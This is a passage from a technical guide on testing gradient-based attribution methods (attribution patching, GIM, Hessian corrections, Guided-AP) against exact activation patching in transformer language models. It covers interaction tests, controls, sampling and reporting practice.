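To check that redistribution happens in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for important attention weights where several tokens had nearly the same gradient. They found between 65 and 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. GIM's softmax gradient also predicted the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient. Because they selected cases that met the conditions for redundancy, the results confirm that the mechanism exists but don't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on it.

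When used to score edges on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM had an average area under the faithfulness curve of 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. GIM scored highest on all but one combination, indirect object identification in GPT-2, where exact patching of each edge scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24.

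On the benchmark's other measure, the area between the curve and 1, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG. The first measure uses signed scores, while Edin and colleagues computed the second from absolute scores, so they suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones.

Their tests with parts of GIM switched off also give little support to the idea that the flatter softmax explains GIM's success. These tests removed tokens from a prompt in order of attribution score and measured the damage. For Gemma 2 2B on a question-answering dataset, the full method scored 0.59. It scored 0.09 without the halving, 0.37 without the fixed normalisation scale, and 0.53 without the flatter softmax. The other models and datasets mostly showed the same pattern, and in some cases switching off the flatter softmax improved the score. Most of the benefit came from the halving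 and the fixed scale, which GIM shares with LRP. The tests scored tokens, not edges, so the flatter softmax may matter more for circuits.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested GIM on the single-component question instead, measuring relative error on the largest effects of individual heads. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18% and GIM had an error of 55%. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching found 46% of the top five heads and GIM found 24%. The exception was a task in which GPT-2 completed a range of years, where GIM's error was 41% and attribution patching's was 44%.

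A method can do well on the benchmark and badly on this test because they measure different things. For a redundant token or head, a good estimate of its share in a joint effect is a bad estimate of its effect on its own. Halving can also shrink correct scores. If a head affects the output only through the values that two later heads copy, and attention stays the same, the ordinary gradient may be exact while GIM divides it by four. GIM does not reduce the score of a head that writes directly to the output, so halving can change the ranking of heads as well as the scale of their scores.

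The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it describes its version of GIM only as a change to the softmax's backward pass. If that version left out the halving, the halving can't explain the result. In the same study's comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM had a lower error on heads than attribution patching, 2.6% against 4.4%. That comparison covered heads in general, so GIM may help with typical heads while misestimating the largest. The evidence is enough to advise against using GIM for single effects without checking it, but it doesn't show which part of GIM causes the errors.

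### Testing pairs directly

The surest way to test whether two components interact is to patch both at once. The experimenter runs the model with neither component replaced, with each replaced alone, and with both replaced, then computes I from the four values of the metric. Using the same prompts for all four runs keeps differences between prompts from adding noise.

For components that support the metric, a negative I means the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses, as with the redundant pair. A positive I means the joint loss is smaller than that sum, as with the product. Papers label these results inconsistently. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found that removing a whole group of heads did far more damage than the summed damage from removing its parts, and attributes this to redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses "redundancy" for the opposite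 result. In one medical language model, the effect of removing selected heads and neurons together was about 24% smaller than the sum of the effects of removing each set alone. The two sets may lie one after the other on the same path, so that breaking it twice does no more damage than breaking it once. Reporting all four values of the metric avoids the confusion.

The interaction also depends on the metric. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.8, removing either component alone halves it to 0.4, and removing both lowers it to 0.2. Then I is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.8 = +0.2 in probability, but zero in log-probability, because each removal alone subtracts log 2 and removing both subtracts 2 log 2. A claim that two components interact should therefore name the metric.

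*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) used mean ablation to map all 45 pairs among ten GPT-2 heads involved in indirect object identification. The most redundant roles were duplicate-token heads and induction heads, which can both signal that a name has occurred before. The strongest cooperation was between induction heads and the heads that stop the model from attending to the repeated name. Three heads, including the name mover 9.9, had almost no effect when removed alone but took part in sizeable pair effects, so a shortlist based on single effects would have left them out.

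The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. Second derivatives offer an approximation. For small changes δ_a and δ_b,

I ≈ δ_a · H_ab · δ_b

where H_ab contains the mixed second derivatives, which say how the gradient for *a* changes as *b* changes. These are the off-diagonal blocks of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For the product and the redundant pair, the formula gives exactly +1 and −1.

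*When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that the number of extra backward passes needed to measure all these interaction terms grows with the square of the number of components. Within one layer, fewer passes are needed because a single pass gives one component's interactions with all the others, but the number of results to store still grows with the square. *SmoothHess* (2023), a method for finding interactions between input features, describes this as a common problem for interaction methods. For a typical ImageNet image, the table of interactions has about 10 billion entries.

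Second derivatives can also miss redundancy. If m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and both activations are 1, removing either component alone has no effect but removing both lowers the metric by 1, so I is −1. But the metric is flat around the original activations, so every first and second derivative there is zero. *SmoothHess* addresses this by computing the Hessian of a smoothed version of the network, which reflects nearby changes in slope.

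Integrated Hessians, the method of *Explaining Explanations* (2020), instead averages the second derivatives along a path. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to one feature and then to the other, and its values divide up the total output. For the product *ab*, it assigns 0.25 to the interaction of *a* with *b*, 0.25 to the interaction of *b* with *a*, and the remaining 0.5 to the components on their own. A tester therefore can't compare its values directly with the interaction of 1 from the pair test.

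An experimenter who suspects that a known set of components has backups does not need to test every pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the known set first, then measures how much the effect of removing each remaining component increases compared with the intact model. In GPT-2 Small, with the three name movers as the known set, this means testing 141 other heads instead of 10,296 pairs. A random one of the eight documented backup heads outranked a random other head 94% of the time when heads were ranked by this increase, but only 60% of the time when they were ranked by their ordinary single effects. The search depends on choosing the right set to remove first. Because it looks for components that become more important after a removal, it would miss a pair like the product, in which removing one component makes the other irrelevant.

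## Running a full test and correcting unreliable scores

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a full test covers 156 components. Measuring their exact effects on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences takes 15,600 patched forward passes. Attribution patching takes 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes for the same pairs. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, measuring the exact effects takes about 39 times as much compute as attribution patching.

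In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) ran 1,600 exact patches of attention heads in Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds on an H100 GPU. At that rate, 15,600 patches would take less than two and a half minutes, even though Qwen3-8B is more than 60 times as large as GPT-2 Small. There is therefore little reason to measure only some of GPT-2 Small's components.

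### The order of work

A tester who has already seen the scores can choose a patch input, a metric or a value of *k* that favours one method. Fixing these choices in advance prevents this. A sensible order is:

1. Choose the components, patch inputs, replacement values, metric, direction of patching and measures of agreement, and write them down.
2. Generate 200 sentence pairs. Use 100 to choose settings such as LRP rules, and keep the other 100 for the final comparison.
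3. Check the code on a few pairs.
4. Measure the exact effects on the final 100 pairs and save the value for every component on every pair.
5. Compute each method's scores on the same pairs and save them in the same form.
6. Compare the two tables with their signs, separately for heads and MLP layers. Start with the averages over pairs, then look at individual pairs.
7. Run the controls described below.
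8. If the claim is about a set of components, draw deletion and insertion curves as well.

The tester should keep a pair and its reversed version on the same side of the split, as Zhang and colleagues did. Otherwise the tester would choose settings using sentences nearly identical to those in the final test.

Three checks catch most coding errors. Overwriting a component with its own activation should leave the metric unchanged. Overwriting the whole residual stream after the last layer with its values from the patch run should give exactly the metric on the patch input. Moving a component 1% of the way to its patch value and multiplying the effect by 100 should give almost exactly the attribution patching score. This last check may need double precision, because rounding can hide such a small effect. If the scaled effect still differs from the score, the gradient or the hook is probably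 wrong. If they match but the full patch's effect differs, the cause is a nonlinear step in the model.

The original input should also run at the same batch size and numerical precision as the patched runs. All 156 exact effects are differences from the same m(x), so an error in m(x) shifts them all equally.

### Controls

A random ranking shows how much agreement to expect by chance. With 156 components, two unrelated lists of ten share 0.64 components on average, so an overlap of six out of ten is far above chance. An overlap of 20 out of 50 is only weak evidence of real agreement, because two unrelated lists of that length share about 16.

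The exact-effect ranking gives the best possible result when the goal is to find the most important components. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find them. A perfect ranking needs one pass per component found, and they compared every other method with that count. In a deletion test, the exact ranking doesn't set an upper limit, because other rankings can beat it.

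Exact effects also help show how much the choice of prompts matters. The tester can rank the components by their exact effects on 50 pairs and compare that ranking with the one from the other 50. If the rank correlation between the two halves is only 0.9, the tester can't expect scores from one half to correlate much above 0.9 with exact effects from the other. Scores and exact effects from the same pairs can agree more closely, because both reflect whatever is unusual about those sentences.

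Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary between sentences. They patched edges, not whole components, in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. With that much variation, the standard error of an average effect is about 5% of its value for 100 pairs and about 16% for ten.

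For edge attribution patching, the standard deviation of the scores often exceeded their mean. Both were generally smaller than for the exact effects, but the mean shrank proportionally more, which raised the ratio of standard deviation to mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the approximation adds noise, but the ratio could also rise if the gradient misses part of the effect on many sentences.

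Bootstrapping the saved tables gives confidence intervals for every measure of agreement without new model runs. Each resample should draw whole pairs, because the 156 errors on one sentence are not independent. The effects and the scores should use the same draw.

The same resamples show whether the list of important components is stable. Méloux and colleagues reran circuit discovery with EAP-IG on 100 resampled datasets for each of three models and three tasks. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, or about 89% of edges shared.

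They also changed the settings instead of the data, and some of the resulting circuits barely overlapped. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant had a Jaccard index of 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits in that comparison had only 3 to 12 edges, and each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of the sentences. They may well disagree because they don't reproduce the model's behaviour. The result is therefore stronger evidence that faithfulness needs checking than that faithful circuits would differ this much.

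### When the full reference takes too long

Models have many more neurons than heads. Zhang and colleagues needed 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, to patch every neuron in one layer of Gemma-2-9B on one prompt pair. At that rate, patching all 42 layers on 100 pairs would take roughly three to six days.

A stratified sample makes this manageable. The tester sorts the components by the size of their attribution patching scores, divides the list into eight equal groups, and draws the same number at random from each. This guarantees that the sample includes low-ranked components, which is where missed components are. If the tester draws extra components from the top group, each measured component needs a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number measured in that group. For example, if the tester measures only one component from a group of 100, that component gets a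 weight of 100, and each component in a fully measured group gets a weight of 1.

A small sample can't rule out rare misses. A layer of 14,336 neurons splits into eight groups of 1,792. If none of 50 neurons sampled from a group has a large effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the group that does is still about 6%, or roughly 100 neurons. Sampling 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. Patching a random subset of components at once, as Kramár and colleagues do, can cover more of the low-ranked components with the same number of passes.

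### Models with a planted mechanism

All these tests use exact effects as the reference, so they can't detect a poorly chosen patch input. Testing on a model with a known mechanism can. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) provides semi-synthetic transformers with known causal structure for evaluating interpretability methods. If a component belongs to the planted mechanism but has an exact effect of zero, the patch input may have left its activation unchanged, or another component may be compensating for it, and neither is an error in the scores.

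Models with planted mechanisms are better for testing whether a method finds the right components than for testing how accurately it estimates the size of their effects. The errors in attribution patching depend on how saturated the attention is and how large the patches are, and an artificial model may differ from an ordinary language model in both. Even if a method does well on an artificial model, its scores still need to be checked against exact patching in the model under study.

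### The error as a curvature term

Attribution patching extends a straight line from the original activation, so it goes wrong when the metric curves. *When Attribution Patching Lies* writes the error as

exact effect − AtP score = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in activation, a′ − a, and H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to that component's activation. If the activation is a single number, δᵀHδ is the second derivative times the squared change. If it is a vector, δᵀHδ is the sum of δ_i H_ij δ_j over all pairs of entries.

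H depends on everything between the component and the metric. For MLP neurons scored before their activation function, the paper found that the metric's second derivative differed from that of the activation function alone by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the scores with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

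The paper uses this result to explain why AtP* and GIM fall short, but neither method uses that quantity. AtP*, for instance, recomputes the softmax exactly. In the paper's own comparison on the heads of Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the Hessian correction lowered it to 1.0%.

The **Hessian correction** adds the missing term to the score:

corrected score = AtP score + ½ δᵀHδ

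The experimenter can compute δᵀHδ without building the full Hessian. They run a backward pass to get the gradient and keep its computation graph. A second backward pass differentiates the gradient's dot product with δ, which gives Hδ, and the dot product of Hδ with δ gives δᵀHδ.

The **reliability score** divides the size of the correction by the size of the original score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |AtP score|)

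A value near zero means curvature at the original activation barely changes the estimate. A value of 1 means the correction is as large as the score.

In the saturated attention example, the metric is sigmoid(*s*) and *s* falls from 5 to −5. The slope at 5 is 0.00665 and the second derivative is −0.00656. The attribution patching score is −0.066 and the correction is ½ × 100 × (−0.00656) = −0.328, so R is 4.9. This high R correctly indicates that the score is unreliable, but the corrected score of −0.394 is only 40% of the exact effect.

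The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and the Hessian term at the start of each:

score = Σ [ gradient at a_k · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(a_k) (δ/K) ], with a_k = a + kδ/K for k = 0 to K − 1

| Method | Predicted change in sigmoid(s) |
|---|---|
| AtP | −0.066 |
| One correction | −0.394 |
| Two steps | −1.365 |
| Five steps | −0.994 |
| Exact effect | −0.987 |

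Two steps overshoot because the second step starts at *s* = 0, where the curve is steepest and its second derivative is zero. Five steps come within 1% of the exact effect. If the second derivatives change smoothly along the path, the paper's error bound falls with the square of the number of steps, K, so doubling K cuts the bound to a quarter.

That bound is not guaranteed in practice, because it depends on how fast the Hessian can change anywhere along the path, and the paper estimated this rate from three points. The resulting bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the correct rate, it would have held for all of them, so some of the estimates were too low.

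### A flat start defeats the correction

In the earlier flat-region example, where m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and *a* falls from 2 to 0, attribution patching estimates an effect of 0, but the exact effect is −1. The second derivative at a = 2 is also zero, so the single correction leaves the estimate at 0. The reliability score is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The paper treats any component with an attribution score of exactly zero as unreliable, so this one is still flagged.

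Even that warning disappears if the metric also includes a small additional path, 0.1a. The gradient at a = 2 is then 0.1, and the second derivative is still zero. Attribution patching gives −0.2, but the exact effect is −1.2. The reliability score is 0, the best possible value.

Five steps give −0.8 for the original metric because two of the five starting points lie on the slope. The ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its corner, so the Hessian terms contribute nothing and the method reduces to a crude form of integrated gradients. GELU and softmax are smooth, but their nearly flat regions cause similar failures.

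### How well the reliability score works

*When Attribution Patching Lies* tested 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see whether R above 0.3 identifies scores that are wrong by more than 50%. The threshold flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad scores (recall), but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad (precision).

At these rates, the screen flags 400 of every 1,000 components. Of those flags, 144 are correct and 256 are false alarms. Another 18 bad scores are among the 600 components without a flag, so passing the screen lowers the chance that a score is badly wrong from about 16% to 3%. The screen is useful if an exact patch follows each flag, but a flag alone is weak evidence against a score.

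The same threshold gives different results on other sets of components. In a test reported in an appendix, it flags only 7% of components in the same model, and correcting those lowers the median error by just 10%. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the heads flagged at a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head. A tester therefore needs to choose the threshold using a sample whose exact effects are known.

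Using R to decide where to apply the single correction also saves no compute. R's numerator is the correction up to sign and a factor of 2, so computing R already gives the corrected score. The paper reports that its selective procedure takes 28% of the compute of full correction, but that figure appears to leave out computing R. Screening with R can save compute when the next step takes more work, as the multi-step correction does.

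The type of component is a simpler guide to which scores may be unreliable. In the paper's tests, attribution patching had a median error of 4% to 7% for attention heads and 4% to 6% for neurons after their activation function. The error was 33% to 35% for neurons before the activation function and 42% to 45% for the residual stream. Scores for sparse autoencoder latents had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, based on about 2,500 latents in each of two GPT-2 layers.

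### The reported accuracy

The main comparison in the paper measures the relative error on the five heads with the largest exact effects. These are seven of its 14 combinations of model and task, with all values in per cent:

| Model and task | AtP | One correction | Five steps | One-component IG, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
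| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2, range of years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The single correction reduced this error by 4% to 62% in 12 of the 14 combinations and reached 72% in one. In the remaining combination, Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, it more than doubled the error. The 72% to 90% reduction quoted in the text matches an appendix that reports the median error over all heads, so the correction helps typical heads much more than the important ones.

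The one combination above 72% is Gemma-2-2B on the range of years, where the error fell from 7.4% to 0.6%. According to a note under the table, the other methods have no results there because Gemma splits two-digit numbers into several tokens, which the task doesn't allow. It is unclear why this problem would not also affect the two values the table does give.

The results in the last two columns are more puzzling. The paper notes that one-component integrated gradients should converge to the exact effect. The multi-step correction should too. Both come close on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but in Pythia-410M their errors level off at 17% to 18% on that task and about 64% on factual prompts. With 35 points instead of ten, integrated gradients still had an error of 18.5% on the indirect-object task.

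Neither the main text nor the appendices explain this. The paper attributes the single correction's failure on Pythia-410M to an unusually large patch, but a large patch would not stop a method with many small steps from converging. The two methods level off at nearly the same error, which suggests that they estimate the same quantity but that the reference measures a different one. For example, the runs could differ in the patched position or the direction of patching. The appendix describes integrated gradients as keeping all other activations at their original values. If the code did this for later layers too, the method would estimate only a direct effect.

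Until someone finds the cause, the factual results are poor evidence about how accurate any of these methods can be. The simplest test would be to increase the number of points to several hundred for one head on one prompt and see whether the score reaches the exact effect.

The corrections improved some rankings. In GPT-2, head 4.11, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.765. Attribution patching scored it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The single correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, five-step scores beat EAP-IG on both circuit measures in five of six combinations of model and task.

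### Correction or exact patch

An exact patch takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. The Hessian correction for the same component takes at least one extra backward pass and still leaves some error, so the correction would be worth using only if one calculation could correct many components.

The paper proposes such a shortcut, which moves all components together, computes Hδ once and takes each component's part of the result. But that part also includes the component's interactions with all the others. In the earlier product example, m = ab, neither component has curvature of its own, so attribution patching correctly gives −1 for each. The shortcut adds 0.5 to each score, giving −0.5, which is each component's share of the joint effect.

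These interactions can be much larger than the head's own curvature, the term used in the correction. Zhang and colleagues found that, across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, the combined size of a head's interaction terms was typically 77 times its own curvature. The shortcut is therefore unsuitable for single effects.

Zhang and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed the proper one-component version on neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The Hessian methods and integrated gradients corrected the 256 neurons with the largest scores in each layer and left the rest alone. These are their results for indirect-object prompts:

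| Method | Relative error over the layer | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| AtP | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One Hessian correction | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Four-step correction | 1.31% | 131.5 |
| One-component IG, four points | 1.31% | 73.8 |
| Exact patches of all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 125.2 |

The four-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patching of the whole layer. Much of this gap may exist because exact patches are easy to run in large batches, and a better implementation of the correction could narrow it. Even so, a tester who finds a suspicious score should normally patch that component exactly.

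The Hessian term is still worth computing when testing a single neuron with many replacement values. The second derivative is the same for all of them, so computing it once can correct the scores for 20 patch inputs, while exact patching needs 20 forward passes.

### Learning corrections from exact measurements

An exact measurement also reveals the error of the score it replaces. Guided-AP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses these known errors to correct components that nobody has measured. On a single prompt pair, it works in four steps:

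1. Draw a stratified sample of 64 neurons from the layer and patch them exactly.
2. Compute the median difference between their exact effects and their scores.
3. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining scores exactly.
4. Add the median difference to the scores of all the other neurons.

The median matters because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median of 0.03 is close to four of them, while correcting by the mean of 0.20 would make those four scores less accurate.

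On three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact patches of the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the highest-scoring neurons, the shift increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task and nearly doubled it on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-9B.

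The correction improves the sizes of the scores more than their order. Adding one number to every unmeasured score leaves their signed order unchanged, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The time saved also depends on the target. To reach an error of 1% on indirect-object prompts, exact patching alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took less time than Guided-AP. On factual prompts, Guided-AP missed the target.

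Another version of Guided-AP corrects scores averaged over many prompts. Each head's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts and added each head's mean error to its average score on new prompts. This correction reduced the error of the averages on factual completion by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, but increased it by 52% on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B.

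The increase probably occurred because Zhang and colleagues mostly measured each head on prompts where its score was large, and its errors there may not be typical. Suppose a head's error is −1 on the fifth of prompts where its score is large and 0 on the rest. Its average error is −0.2, but measuring only the high-scoring prompts gives −1. Correcting for an error of −1 leaves an average error of 0.8, four times as large as before. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias.

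Learning the corrections also takes time. Where they helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that they would make up that time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a test with 100 pairs, exact patching is a better use of compute.

### What to report

A reader can judge a test only if the report includes the choices from the first step of the protocol and the number of pairs used for tuning and for testing. The results should include:

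- a scatter plot of signed scores against exact effects, with heads and MLP layers in different colours
- at least one measure each for size, order and missed components, with bootstrap intervals
- the same measures for a random ranking and for exact effects from the other half of the pairs
- how often each component in the shortlist stays there across resamples
- the number of forward and backward passes, and the running time with its hardware

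Publishing the full table of exact effects, with one value per component and pair, lets others test new scores without repeating the patching.

When scores and exact effects disagree, the pattern often narrows down the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One-component IG stays away from the exact effect as points increase | The score and the reference use different interventions | Compare positions, direction and frozen activations, then try a 1% patch |
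| All scores miss by about the same amount | An error in m(x), or a shared bias in the scores | Rerun the original input with the patched batch, then test the median shift |
| AtP is near zero for a query or key with a large exact effect | Saturated attention | Recompute the softmax |
| AtP and R are near zero for another component with a large exact effect | A flat region at the original activation | Measure the metric at several points along the patch |
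| AtP is accurate but RelP is near zero | An effect through the normalisation scale | Let the scale change in the backward pass |
| AtP is large but the exact effect is small | A backup, or a patch that ends in a flat region | Measure the direct effect, then patch later components too |
| Joint-path IG or GIM is large but the exact effect is small | Redundant components | Patch the suspected pair together |
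| LRP matches zero ablation but not patching | Different baselines | Use RelP with the patch activation |
| Pearson is high but Spearman is low | One component dominates, or many effects are close to zero | Remove the largest component and check the overlap at *k* |
| Averages agree but individual pairs do not | Errors of opposite sign cancel | Report the error for each pair |
| Single effects agree but the deletion curve is poor | Interactions between components | Compare the joint effect with the sum of single effects |
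| The shortlist changes between resamples | Too few pairs, or nearly equal effects | Add pairs and report how often each component appears |
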